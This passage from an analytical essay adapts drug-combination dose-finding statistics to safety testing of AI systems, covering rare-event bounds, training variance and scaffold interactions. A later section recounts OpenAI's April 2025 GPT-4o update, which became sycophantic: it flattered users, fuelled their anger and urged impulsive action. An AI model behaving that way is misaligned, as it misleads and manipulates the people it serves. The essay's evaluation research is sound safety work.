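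BOIN's default boundaries fail in the same way as the 3+3 rule at the low target rates an AI developer would want. With a target of 1 stopping event in 1,000 runs, the boundaries for moving up and down are 0.078% and 0.119%, so three runs without a stopping event would be enough to approve the next step. A developer would have to set a minimum batch size before using the boundaries.

All these methods also assume monotonicity, meaning that risk never falls as a level rises, and post-training can break this assumption. Suppose a release adds permissions together with a round of safety training, and the training lowers the true rate of stopping events at the old permissions from 2% to 0.4%. Isotonic regression would treat the fall as noise. With equal numbers of runs, it would assign both versions a rate of 1.2%, understating the older version's risk and tripling the newer version's. Where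 risk falls along an axis, the developer would have to reverse the order of its levels or drop the assumption.

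## How many observations a joint search needs

Any of these search rules can produce a recommendation from a few dozen patients, but the recommendation is often wrong. Statisticians measure how often by simulation. They invent a grid, called a scenario, give every cell a true DLT probability, and run a design through thousands of imaginary trials in which chance decides who has a DLT. Because they know the true probabilities, they can count how many trials end at a correct cell, how many end at one that is too toxic, and how many patients receive an overdose.

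### Simulated trials with 36 to 60 patients

Three studies compare combination designs in this way. *Competing designs for drug combination in phase I dose-finding clinical trials* (Riviere, Dubois and Zohar, 2014) tested six designs, *Evaluation of Phase I Clinical Trial Designs for Combinational Agents* (Wang, Sayour and Lee, 2022) tested nine, and Barnett and colleagues tested eight. All three set a target of 30% and simulated each scenario 2,000 times. The table averages each design's results over the scenarios and gives the lowest and highest averages.

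| Study | Grid | Patients | Trials that picked a correct cell | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riviere and colleagues | 5×3 | 60 | 44–53% | 14–20 DLTs per trial (18 expected at the target) |
| Wang and colleagues | 5×3 and 4×4 | 60 | 41–61% | 16–35% of patients dosed above the target |
| Barnett and colleagues | 3×3 | 36 | 31–48% | 9–37% of trials recommended a cell that was too toxic |

With 36 patients, no design could have come close to choosing a correct cell in 100% of trials. Barnett and colleagues also calculated a benchmark, which assumes that investigators know how every patient would have reacted to every combination. Even with that information, the benchmark chose a correct cell in only 55% of trials on average, and in about 35% in the hardest scenario. Accuracy improves slowly as trials get larger. Riviere and colleagues increased the number of patients in four scenarios, and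 most designs still fell short of 100% at 300 patients.

The location of the target cells matters as much as the design. When three cells on one diagonal were at the target, the four model-based designs in Riviere and colleagues' study found one of them in at least 66% of trials. When the only target cell was in the middle of the grid, they found it in 44–55%. They did worst when risk stayed at or below 15% until the second drug reached its top dose and then rose steeply, finding the one correct cell in 3–6% of trials. Two simpler up-and-down rules found it in 21–25%, probably because they explored more neighbouring cells.

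Searching a single path can beat searching the whole grid if the path happens to cross a target cell. Riviere and colleagues ran a single-drug design along seven of the grid's 15 cells. In the scenario with one target cell in the middle, the path crossed that cell and the design succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 55% for the best grid search. In the two scenarios where the path missed every target cell, the design could not succeed.

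The studies disagree about which design is best. In Barnett and colleagues' trials, POCRM picked a correct cell 32% of the time and an overly toxic one 37% of the time, the worst safety record of the eight designs. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, it was the most accurate design, at 61%, and gave 24% of patients a dose above the target. The studies used different grids, patient numbers and settings, and the settings alone can have large effects. When Wang and colleagues changed POCRM's skeleton, its success rate rose from 54% to 73% in one scenario and fell from 48% to 35% in another. Investigators can't tune a design to the true scenario because they don't know which one it is.

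For that reason, Wang and colleagues favour BOIN and the similar Keyboard design, which were never among the worst. BOIN averaged 56% correct in their simulations, but it still gave about a quarter of patients a dose above the target. Barnett and colleagues' figures may slightly overstate the performance of all the designs, since they tuned each one on four of the scenarios they later used for scoring.

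Different designs can also recommend different doses from the same patient outcomes. Barnett and colleagues replayed the neratinib trial that had searched the grid, using three doses of each drug and 36 patients. They gave every design the same list of outcomes, partly real and partly simulated from the trial's results. BOIN recommended 200 mg of neratinib with 25 mg of temsirolimus. A logistic model, the most accurate design in their simulations, recommended 160 mg with 50 mg. Another design recommended 160 mg with 75 mg, where four of nine patients had DLTs.

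### The poor record of 3+3

None of these three studies included the 3+3 rule, but a working group of the American Statistical Association included it in a comparison of seven combination designs. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) report in *Accuracy and Safety of Novel Designs for Phase I Drug-Combination Oncology Trials* that 3+3 performed poorly and often failed to find the maximum tolerated combination. Some model-based designs were accurate but unsafe, and others were safe but inaccurate. The group preferred BOIN and the waterfall design for their balance of accuracy and safety.

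Single-drug simulations support the same conclusion. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* found that the 3+3 design generally picked the correct dose less often than model-based and model-assisted designs. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* found that the 3+3 design gave a large percentage of patients too low a dose and was never the most accurate design.

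The rule's pass probabilities explain the underdosing. The first ladder of the hypothetical grid has DLT probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 48% and 60%, and the rule allows escalation past the first four doses with probabilities of 97%, 81%, 49% and 20%. If the trial recommends the dose below the one where it stopped, it must pass the first three doses and stop at the fourth to recommend the 30% dose. The probability of this is 0.97 × 0.81 × 0.49 × 0.80, or about 32%. In 61% of trials it recommends a lower dose or none at all, and in the remaining 8% it recommends a dose that is too toxic. These odds assume the ladder contains a correct cell, which a real trial cannot guarantee.

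### Near-zero targets and the rule of three

All these designs use observed harm to locate the limit. A 36-patient trial near a 30% target produces about 11 DLTs. An AI developer who tolerates one stopping event in 1,000 runs would see at least one event in only 3.5% of 36-run tests at that limit. In the other tests, the search would have no events to work from, and POCRM could not start its model.

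At such low rates the useful question is how high the true rate could be when the developer has seen no events. Suppose that each run produces a stopping event with probability p and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty-six clean runs give an upper bound of about 8%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, the figure in the physician's essay.

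Testing all 16 cells of the two-level, four-axis grid to that standard takes 16 × 3,000 = 48,000 clean runs. With three levels per axis it takes 243,000. Several complications raise the number further:

- **Confidence across the grid.** Each bound has a 5% chance of passing a cell whose true rate is at the limit. To keep the chance of any such mistake among 16 cells below 5%, a developer can divide the 5% by 16. Each cell then needs ln(320) × 1,000, or about 5,800 runs, and the grid needs about 92,000.
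- **Safe cells that fail.** A cell with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of producing at least one event in 3,000 runs. If all 16 cells were that safe, the chance that every one came through clean would be under 1%.
- **Extra runs after an event.** One event in about 4,750 runs gives the same upper bound as none in 3,000. But a developer who starts with 3,000 runs and extends the test only after seeing one event would pass a cell at the limit 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The plan for extensions has to be part of the calculation from the start.

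The runs must also be independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. If a behaviour appears every time on some tasks and never on others, 30 runs on each of 100 tasks give only 100 independent observations. This raises the upper bound to 3%, thirty times the intended limit.

### How much monotonicity would save

If monotonicity holds, a clean test of a high cell also covers every cell below it. Suppose the programming assistant completes 3,000 clean runs with all four axes raised. Its rate of stopping events is then probably below 1 in 1,000, and no cell with fewer axes raised can have a higher rate.

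| Cells tested | Runs needed | Cells covered if all tests are clean |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 48,000 | 16 |
| One path, raising one axis at a time | 15,000 | 16 |
| The four cells with exactly three axes raised | 12,000 | 15 |
| The highest cell alone | 3,000 | 16 |

The plan that needs the fewest observations starts with the riskiest cell, so a developer could consider it only in an isolated environment. A stopping event in that cell also would not show which axes to lower. The path avoids both problems but needs five times as many observations.

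If the highest cell fails, the developer has to find the boundary and certify the cells just inside it. Monotonicity limits the number of runs here too, because certifying a cell also covers every cell below it. The developer therefore only has to certify cells that don't rank above or below one another. In this grid the largest set of such cells is the six with exactly two axes raised, so certifying any acceptable region takes at most 6 × 3,000 = 18,000 clean runs. Cells well outside the region take few runs to reject. If the true rate is 1%, 300 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one event.

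These savings disappear where monotonicity fails, and measurements of AI systems give reasons to doubt that monotonicity holds. Where it fails, a clean result in a high cell provides no bound for the cells below. A developer who wanted to rely on the assumption would have to use some of the saved observations to test lower cells directly.

### One trained model is one observation

Running one trained model thousands of times can establish how that model behaves, but it gives almost no information about what would happen if the developer trained the model again by the same recipe. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data, so two training runs can produce models with different flaws.

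Suppose a training recipe produces a good model half the time, with a stopping-event rate of 1 in 10,000, and a bad one half the time, with a rate of 1 in 100. A 3,000-run test would almost certainly catch a bad model. If the developer trains a good model and it passes, the developer can reasonably release that model, but the result does not establish that the recipe is safe. For one clean model, the exact equation behind the rule of three is (1 − q)¹ = 0.05, where q is the share of training runs that go wrong. One clean model therefore rules out only values of q above 95%. Three clean models rule out values above 63%, and it takes 59 to rule out values above 5%.

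The same problem affects comparisons between cells. If the bad model happened to have more post-training than the good one, a developer could conclude that post-training raised the rate a hundredfold, when the difference was luck. With k separately trained models per cell and n runs of each, the variance of the cell's average is

σ²_training/k + σ²_run/(kn)

More runs shrink only the second term. When k = 1, the whole of the variance between training runs remains, however large n becomes.

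A developer can change the scaffold or the permissions without retraining, so a 16-cell grid needs only four trained models, one for each combination of scale and post-training. Comparisons between scaffolds on the same model aren't affected by chance differences in training, but comparisons of scale or post-training are. For those comparisons, 48,000 runs on the grid still provide only one observation of each of the four training recipes. Repeating the post-training on the same pretrained model would measure part of the variation from training, but not the part that comes from pretraining.

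### Evidence from agent leaderboards

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured a similar limit for scaffolds. Their main data are 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. They estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the models, the tasks, the scaffolds and the ways these combine. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects the differences being measured. For ranking models on one benchmark it is

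V_model / (V_model + V_model×task/t + V_model×scaffold/s + V_rest/(ts))

where t is the number of tasks, s is the number of scaffolds, and each V is a variance. The term V_model×scaffold measures how far a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. Adding tasks removes the second and fourth terms of the denominator but leaves the third. If V_model×scaffold were as large as V_model and the benchmark used two scaffolds, reliability could never exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. Four scaffolds would raise the ceiling to 0.80.

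Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, but rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities of only 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliabilities of the model rankings by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

Each cell in a joint search is a fixed system, and ordinary repeated testing appears to rank fixed systems well. Tests with several scaffolds are needed to show that a larger model is better or worse regardless of scaffold. A stopping rule, though, depends on the absolute rate of an event, and Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Their data also concern success at tasks, not harmful behaviour, and some of their estimates are very uncertain because most benchmarks had only two scaffolds.

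Their formula has no term for repeated training runs, so extending it to them is an inference. But the arithmetic is the same, because when a test samples a source of variation only once, that variation limits what the test can detect, however many tasks are added.

Adding tasks from different benchmarks worked better than adding the same number to one. Hardy and colleagues project that moving from one benchmark to nine raises the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that a balanced selection costing about $19,000 would match the full set of tests, which cost more than $47,000. The full set works out to roughly $1.60 a run, and at that price 48,000 runs would cost about $75,000. If each run were a $1 million attempt by an expert team, as in the physician's essay, the same number would cost $48 billion.

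### Forecasting behaviours too rare to observe

The number of runs the rule of three requires grows in inverse proportion to the rate being tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from smaller tests. It uses the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single attempt at a particular query or task produces the behaviour. Most tasks have a tiny elicitation probability and a few have a much larger one. The method estimates the largest probability to expect when a system handles many more tasks than the developer tested.

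1. The developer draws a sample of tasks similar to those expected in use.
2. For each task, the developer estimates the elicitation probability p by repeated attempts. If the behaviour consists of producing a specific text, the model's own probability for that text can serve instead, and it can reveal values far too small to observe by sampling.
3. The developer takes the tasks with the highest values and plots the logarithm of the share of tasks above each value against −ln(−ln p). In the upper tail the points tend to fall on a straight line.
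4. Extending the line gives the elicitation probability of the worst task in a larger collection.

In a made-up example, the developer tests 1,000 tasks. One task in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Along the straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity divides −ln p by the same factor, here 1.5.

| Share of tasks | Elicitation probability at or above | Source |
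|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The test would probably have shown no events, but the forecast is that the worst of a million tasks would trigger the behaviour about once in 15 attempts. Jones and colleagues report that they could predict undesirable behaviours for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, the same ratio as in this example.

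The forecast is sensitive to a few extreme tasks. If the one-in-1,000 task had measured 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the last line of the table would fall from 6.5% to 1.2%. The forecast also assumes that untested tasks follow the straight line. That assumption fails if real users bring different kinds of tasks, or if the behaviour depends on a trigger missing from the sample.

Agents are also harder to forecast, because an assistant could delete a customer's records through thousands of command sequences, and the probability of any single text does not represent the probability of the behaviour. The developer has to rely on repeated attempts, which cannot measure a probability of one in a million at reasonable cost. Each forecast also applies only to the cell in which the developer measured the tasks, because a new scaffold or wider permissions can change which tasks are dangerous.

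## When a combination does more harm than its parts predict

Testing every cell is expensive, so it would help to predict a combination's risk from the risks of its parts. That prediction requires a rule for what the parts would do together if they did not interact. If the combination does more harm than the rule predicts, investigators may conclude that its parts interact, but that conclusion holds only relative to the rule they used.

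### Two rules for "no interaction"

Bliss independence, named after the biologist Chester Bliss, treats the drugs as separate chances of harm. Suppose drug A alone causes a DLT in a share p₁ of patients and drug B alone in a share p₂. A patient who takes both avoids a DLT only by escaping both risks, so the joint risk is

p₁₂ = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two drugs cause dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) independently, with risks of 10% and 15%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%. This is slightly less than the sum of the two risks, 25%, because the 1.5% of patients who would have a DLT from each drug alone count only once.

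Loewe additivity, named after the pharmacologist Siegfried Loewe, compares doses instead of risks. Let D₁ be the dose of drug A that alone causes DLTs at some chosen rate, such as 30%, and let D₂ be the matching dose of drug B. Smaller doses d₁ and d₂ taken together should then reach the same rate when

d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1

If D₁ is 100 mg and D₂ is 200 mg, then 50 mg of A with 100 mg of B should cause DLTs in 30% of patients, and so should 25 mg with 150 mg. If a combination causes DLTs in 30% of patients when its fractions of D₁ and D₂ add up to only 0.7, the drugs are more toxic together than the rule predicts.

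The two rules can disagree widely. Suppose 50 mg of drug A alone causes DLTs in 5% of patients, and so does 100 mg of drug B. For the two together, Bliss predicts 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and Loewe predicts 30%. If a trial then observed 20%, an investigator using Bliss would report about twice the expected harm, while one using Loewe would report that the drugs partly protect against each other's harm.

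The better rule depends on how the drugs cause harm. If drug B is drug A in tablets of half the strength, the pair amounts to 100 mg of drug A and the true rate is 30%. Loewe predicts this rate correctly, whereas Bliss implies that the drug interacts with itself. If the drugs damage different organs by unrelated routes, 9.75% is the more sensible expectation, and Loewe wrongly implies a protective effect.

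Loewe's rule also needs a limiting dose for each drug, and for some drugs investigators can't find one. Nivolumab alone reached no limiting dose at up to 10 mg/kg, and ipilimumab alone reached none at up to 20 mg/kg, so 3 mg/kg of each should be at most 3/10 + 3/20 = 0.45 of the combined limit. Yet that combination exceeded the limit in the melanoma trial. Loewe's rule classifies this as a harmful interaction, but the evidence is only three events in six patients.

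### The interaction term in a logistic model

Statisticians often express an interaction as one term in a model. In a 2×2 grid, let x₁ be 0 at the lower dose of drug A and 1 at the higher dose, and define x₂ in the same way for drug B. A logistic model for the DLT probability p is

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of a DLT. Raising drug A multiplies the odds by e^β₁, and raising drug B multiplies them by e^β₂. The last term multiplies the odds by a further e^β₁₂, but only when both drugs are raised.

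Suppose the DLT rate is 10% at d₁₁ and 20% at both d₂₁ and d₁₂. Each single increase then multiplies the odds by 2.25. With β₁₂ = 0, the model predicts odds of 0.111 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 0.56 at d₂₂, or a rate of 36%. If the interaction doubles the odds, the rate becomes 53%. Setting β₁₂ to zero is a third rule for "no interaction", and it does not match the other two. Bliss, for example, predicts 29% for the same increases.

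Small trials estimate β₁₂ poorly because it combines the errors from all four cells:

β₁₂ = logit(p₂₂) − logit(p₂₁) − logit(p₁₂) + logit(p₁₁)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds. The variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of 1/[np(1 − p)] over the cells, where n is the number of patients in each. With nine patients per cell and no true interaction, the standard error is about 1.8, and the 95% interval for e^β₁₂ runs from about 1/30 to 30. A 36-patient trial could therefore miss an interaction that multiplied the odds of harm tenfold. Detecting a threefold interaction with 80% probability takes about 180 patients per cell, or more than 700 in all.

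Real dose-finding trials are in a worse position to estimate the interaction, because they do not spread patients evenly. The 12-patient BOIN trial traced earlier tested d₁₁, d₂₁ and d₂₂ but never d₁₂. Without results for drug B raised on its own, investigators cannot separate its effect from the interaction. Even a balanced trial with nine patients per cell has a 39% chance of no DLTs at d₁₁, which would make the estimated log odds there minus infinity. Investigators avoid this by giving β₁₂ a prior distribution, but in such a small trial the prior largely determines the estimate.

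An AI developer can collect many more observations, but rare events require large samples. If the rates in the four cells were 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.4%, detecting the same threefold interaction would take about 14,000 runs per cell.

Chen and Mozgunov (2024), in *Partial Ordering Bayesian Logistic Regression Model for Phase I Combination Trials*, describe a two-drug method that fits a logistic curve to each drug and models the interaction between them. Their own design keeps POCRM's candidate orderings but uses two parameters instead of one, so that it can also estimate the risk in a control group. In trials with a control group, investigators randomly assign some patients to standard care alone and the rest to standard care plus the new drug. One of their examples is AGILE, a British trial platform for COVID-19 treatments, which split each cohort this way in its study of nitazoxanide.

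In simulations, the two-number model performed about as well as POCRM when the trial had no control group, and far better when it had one. A control group shows investigators how much harm standard care causes in these patients, and so how much the new drug adds. They still cannot establish an interaction, because no patient takes the new drug by itself.

### Two drug combinations stopped for toxicity

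*Hepatotoxicity with combination of vemurafenib and ipilimumab* (Ribas, Hodi and colleagues, 2013) reports a Phase I melanoma trial that ended early because of liver damage. Vemurafenib blocks BRAF, a protein that drives some melanomas. According to the review *Combining targeted therapy and immune checkpoint inhibitors*, the first six patients took the full dose of vemurafenib, 960 mg twice a day, for a month and then received ipilimumab at 3 mg/kg. In four of them, liver enzymes in the blood rose to grade 3 levels within two to five weeks of the first ipilimumab dose.

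The investigators then cut vemurafenib to 720 mg twice a day for a second cohort. Two patients had grade 3 rises and one had a grade 2 rise. These were three of the first four patients treated, according to BioSpace's *Liver Toxicity Brings Melanoma Study on Bristol-Myers Squibb Company/Roche Drugs*. The last two patients in the cohort received only one of the drugs, and the investigators closed the trial. The liver damage caused no symptoms and reversed when patients paused the drugs or took steroids.

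Six patients is a small sample, but four events among them would be surprising under Bliss. Even if each drug alone caused severe liver events in 10% of patients, Bliss would predict 19% for the pair, and the chance of four or more events in six patients would be about 1.4%. Vemurafenib alone also does not explain the timing, since patients had already taken it for a month.

A later trial gave the two drugs one after the other. In *Phase II study of vemurafenib followed by ipilimumab*, 46 patients took vemurafenib for six weeks, then ipilimumab at 10 mg/kg, more than three times the earlier dose. Two patients (4.3%) had severe liver events. The two trials enrolled different patients, but the contrast suggests that much of the harm came from having both drugs in the body at once. However, 32.6% of patients in the later trial had severe skin reactions.

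In the second case, *Safety and tolerability of idelalisib, lenalidomide, and rituximab* (Smith, Pitcher and colleagues, 2017) describes two Phase I trials in patients whose lymphoma had returned. Investigators considered lenalidomide with rituximab safe to build on, and idelalisib had shown promise on its own. The original protocols started patients on all three drugs at once, with idelalisib at 150 mg twice a day and lenalidomide at 10 or 15 mg a day depending on the type of lymphoma. The investigators planned to find the maximum tolerated dose of lenalidomide within this combination.

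Four of the first eight patients had unexpected DLTs:

- a grade 4 sepsis syndrome
- grade 4 low blood pressure with a severe rash and fevers
- a grade 4 rise in liver enzymes with fevers
- a grade 3 lung infection with a severe rash

Symptoms began 9 to 20 days after the start of treatment, around the time of the rituximab infusions. The investigators therefore removed rituximab and enrolled three more patients. Two of them had grade 3 rashes and one had a grade 3 rise in a liver enzyme, and both trials closed permanently.

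The timing had suggested that rituximab was the cause, but severe harm continued without it. The trials had begun with all three drugs, so the investigators had no earlier results for idelalisib with lenalidomide to warn them. Loewe's rule would not have helped much either, because *BCR Signaling Inhibitors* reports that the Phase I trial of idelalisib alone found no maximum tolerated dose at up to 350 mg twice a day.

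A single drug's risk can also depend on who takes it. In *Idelalisib given front-line for treatment of chronic lymphocytic leukemia*, Lampson, Kasar and colleagues (2016) gave patients idelalisib as their first treatment and found early liver damage, mainly in younger patients. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that 52% had severe rises in liver enzymes within two months. Lampson suspected idelalisib alone, because the damage appeared after a median of 28 days, typically before patients started the second drug, ofatumumab, in week eight. If the patients had started both drugs on the same day, and the investigators had predicted the joint risk from older patients who tolerated idelalisib better, the liver damage would have looked like an interaction between the drugs.

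### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave its account a week after the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it in May 2024. For these updates, staff often test many small adjustments to the training process independently, combine them into one model and evaluate that model for launch. After pretraining, the model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to produce responses that score well on several reward signals. Each signal has a weight, and together they cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users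 like the answer.

The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

Before launch, the combined model also generally scored well on offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, which use fixed sets of test questions. Users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results. However, some expert testers who talked to the model at length said its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's managers weighed the positive measurements against these few subjective warnings and launched the model.

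OpenAI had therefore tested the combination, but no evaluation required for launch tracked sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. In trial terms, the review had no stopping event for this harm. The A/B tests were a poor substitute because they relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups by agreeing with people would probably do well on them.

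OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

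OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it could not show which ones mattered.

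Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before launch.

### What would show an interaction in GPT-4o

OpenAI's account fits an interaction, but it fits a simple sum as well. Suppose the old model gave sycophantic answers to 5% of some set of test prompts, and the three named changes alone would have raised this to 8%, 8% and 7%. Adding the increases gives 13%. Bliss, with the background rate counted only once, gives almost the same:

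1 − 0.95 × (0.92/0.95) × (0.92/0.95) × (0.93/0.95) = 12.8%

If the combined model scored 13%, there would be no interaction to explain. Three small increases in sycophancy would have gone unnoticed because nobody was measuring it, and together they would have become large enough for users to see. If the model scored 40%, there would be an interaction under both rules.

Telling these cases apart requires measuring the sycophancy rate on the same prompts for at least five models: the old one, one with each change alone, and the combined one. OpenAI's account doesn't include these rates, but its process included independent tests of the changes, so it could still measure them if it kept those test models. Adding the three models with two changes each would show whether one pair was responsible. Chance differences between training runs could produce a gap of several points, so each model would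 need to be trained more than once.

Dilution of the primary reward signal is a useful case because the two rules would classify it differently. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal has a weight of 1, and each of three changes adds a signal with a weight of 0.25. The sycophancy rate stays at 5% while the primary signal makes up more than 60% of the total weight, and jumps to 40% when the signal's share falls below that threshold.

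| Changes made | Primary signal's share of the weight | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% |
| One | 80% | 5% |
| Two | 67% | 5% |
| Three | 57% | 40% |

Each change looks harmless alone and in pairs, so Bliss predicts 5% for all three together, and the result looks like a strong interaction. Loewe's rule shows no interaction, because the changes are three doses of the same thing. The primary signal's share falls to 60% when the added weight reaches 0.67, so each change uses up 0.25/0.67 = 0.375 of the allowance, and three use up 1.125. In that case the developer could have predicted the trouble by adding up the new weights. The numbers are invented. OpenAI describes only the user ratings as a new reward signal, so the other changes may have worked differently.

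### Converting other gains into training compute

Loewe's rule works only if different increases can be expressed in one unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed such a unit for AI capabilities. They call techniques that improve a model after pretraining "post-training enhancements". These include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and software that turns the model into an agent, so the term covers parts of both the post-training and the scaffolding axes. For each one they estimate the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement:

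1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match it.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

AlphaCode was a system for solving programming problems. A version with 300 million parameters and six enhancements solved 7.5% of the problems, while a plain version with about a billion parameters solved 6.7%. The larger model took about six times as much compute to train, so the six enhancements together improved performance more than a sixfold increase in training compute would have. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of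 the compute of the original training.

Compute-equivalent gain converts an enhancement into the amount of compute that has the same effect, much as Loewe additivity converts a dose of one drug into an equally effective dose of another. The conversion predicts the effect of a combination only if the exchange rate is constant. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and an enhancement adds 7 points to a small model. Its compute-equivalent gain is 10^0.7, or about 5. If that gain is the same at larger scale, a model with ten times the compute and the enhancement should perform like one with 50 times the compute, and score 17 points more than the small model without the enhancement. If the enhancement instead adds 15 points to the larger model, the combined increase is 25 points, and the gain at that scale is about 32.

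Davidson and colleagues do not claim that the rate is constant. They note that asking a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more, and that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough. They calculated each gain at the scale used in the original research and did not try to measure how the gains vary with scale. They estimated the gain from a few sets of enhancements used together, but say it is unclear how much total improvement combined enhancements can provide.

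The figures for Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text, show how uneven the rate can be. Majority voting means generating many answers to each question and submitting the most common one.

| Benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain from fine-tuning and majority voting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| GSM8k | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
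| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |

Adding voting multiplied the gain by about 700 on one mathematics benchmark and by 1.2 on another. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high, because they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The table also has no column for voting without fine-tuning, so, like the BOIN trial that never tested d₁₂, it cannot show whether the two enhancements reinforced each other.

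More recent data also suggest that the exchange rate between scaffolding and compute varies. Hardy and colleagues' 2026 analysis of agent leaderboards found that a model's advantage often depends on its scaffold. If a better scaffold were worth the same multiple of compute to every model, and scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, changing the scaffold would raise all the models' scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Controlled experiments that vary both the model and the scaffold can directly measure how much a model's advantage depends on its scaffold.

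Even if one kind of scaling could be exchanged for another at a constant rate for capability, that rate would not hold for risk. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a search engine and a calculator, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those tests is more than 20. But a model that looks facts up can also pick up false or malicious text while answering, and a larger model that answers from memory cannot. A developer who treated the two as equal doses would miss a stopping event that only the tool-using model can cause.

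## Measured interactions between models, post-training, scaffolding and permissions

In 2026 several teams ran controlled experiments that tested a set of models in each of several scaffolds on the same tasks. Most found that a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it.

### Models and scaffolds on ordinary tasks

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted each question three times in each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and calling tools in a single loop. Another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The third has the model write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

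The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out runs that failed because of an error in Anthropic's web-fetching service.

| Model | Gap on easier questions (Level 1) | Gap on harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
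| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Claude models, which the table lists from weakest to strongest, this held only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7, the strongest, had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. If failed runs count as wrong answers, the gap halves from 28 points to 14. ReAct also had different tools (a full web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), which may explain some of the gap.

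More structure did not always help. Haiku answered 22.6% of the easier questions when it had to write a plan first, its worst result with any of the three scaffolds.

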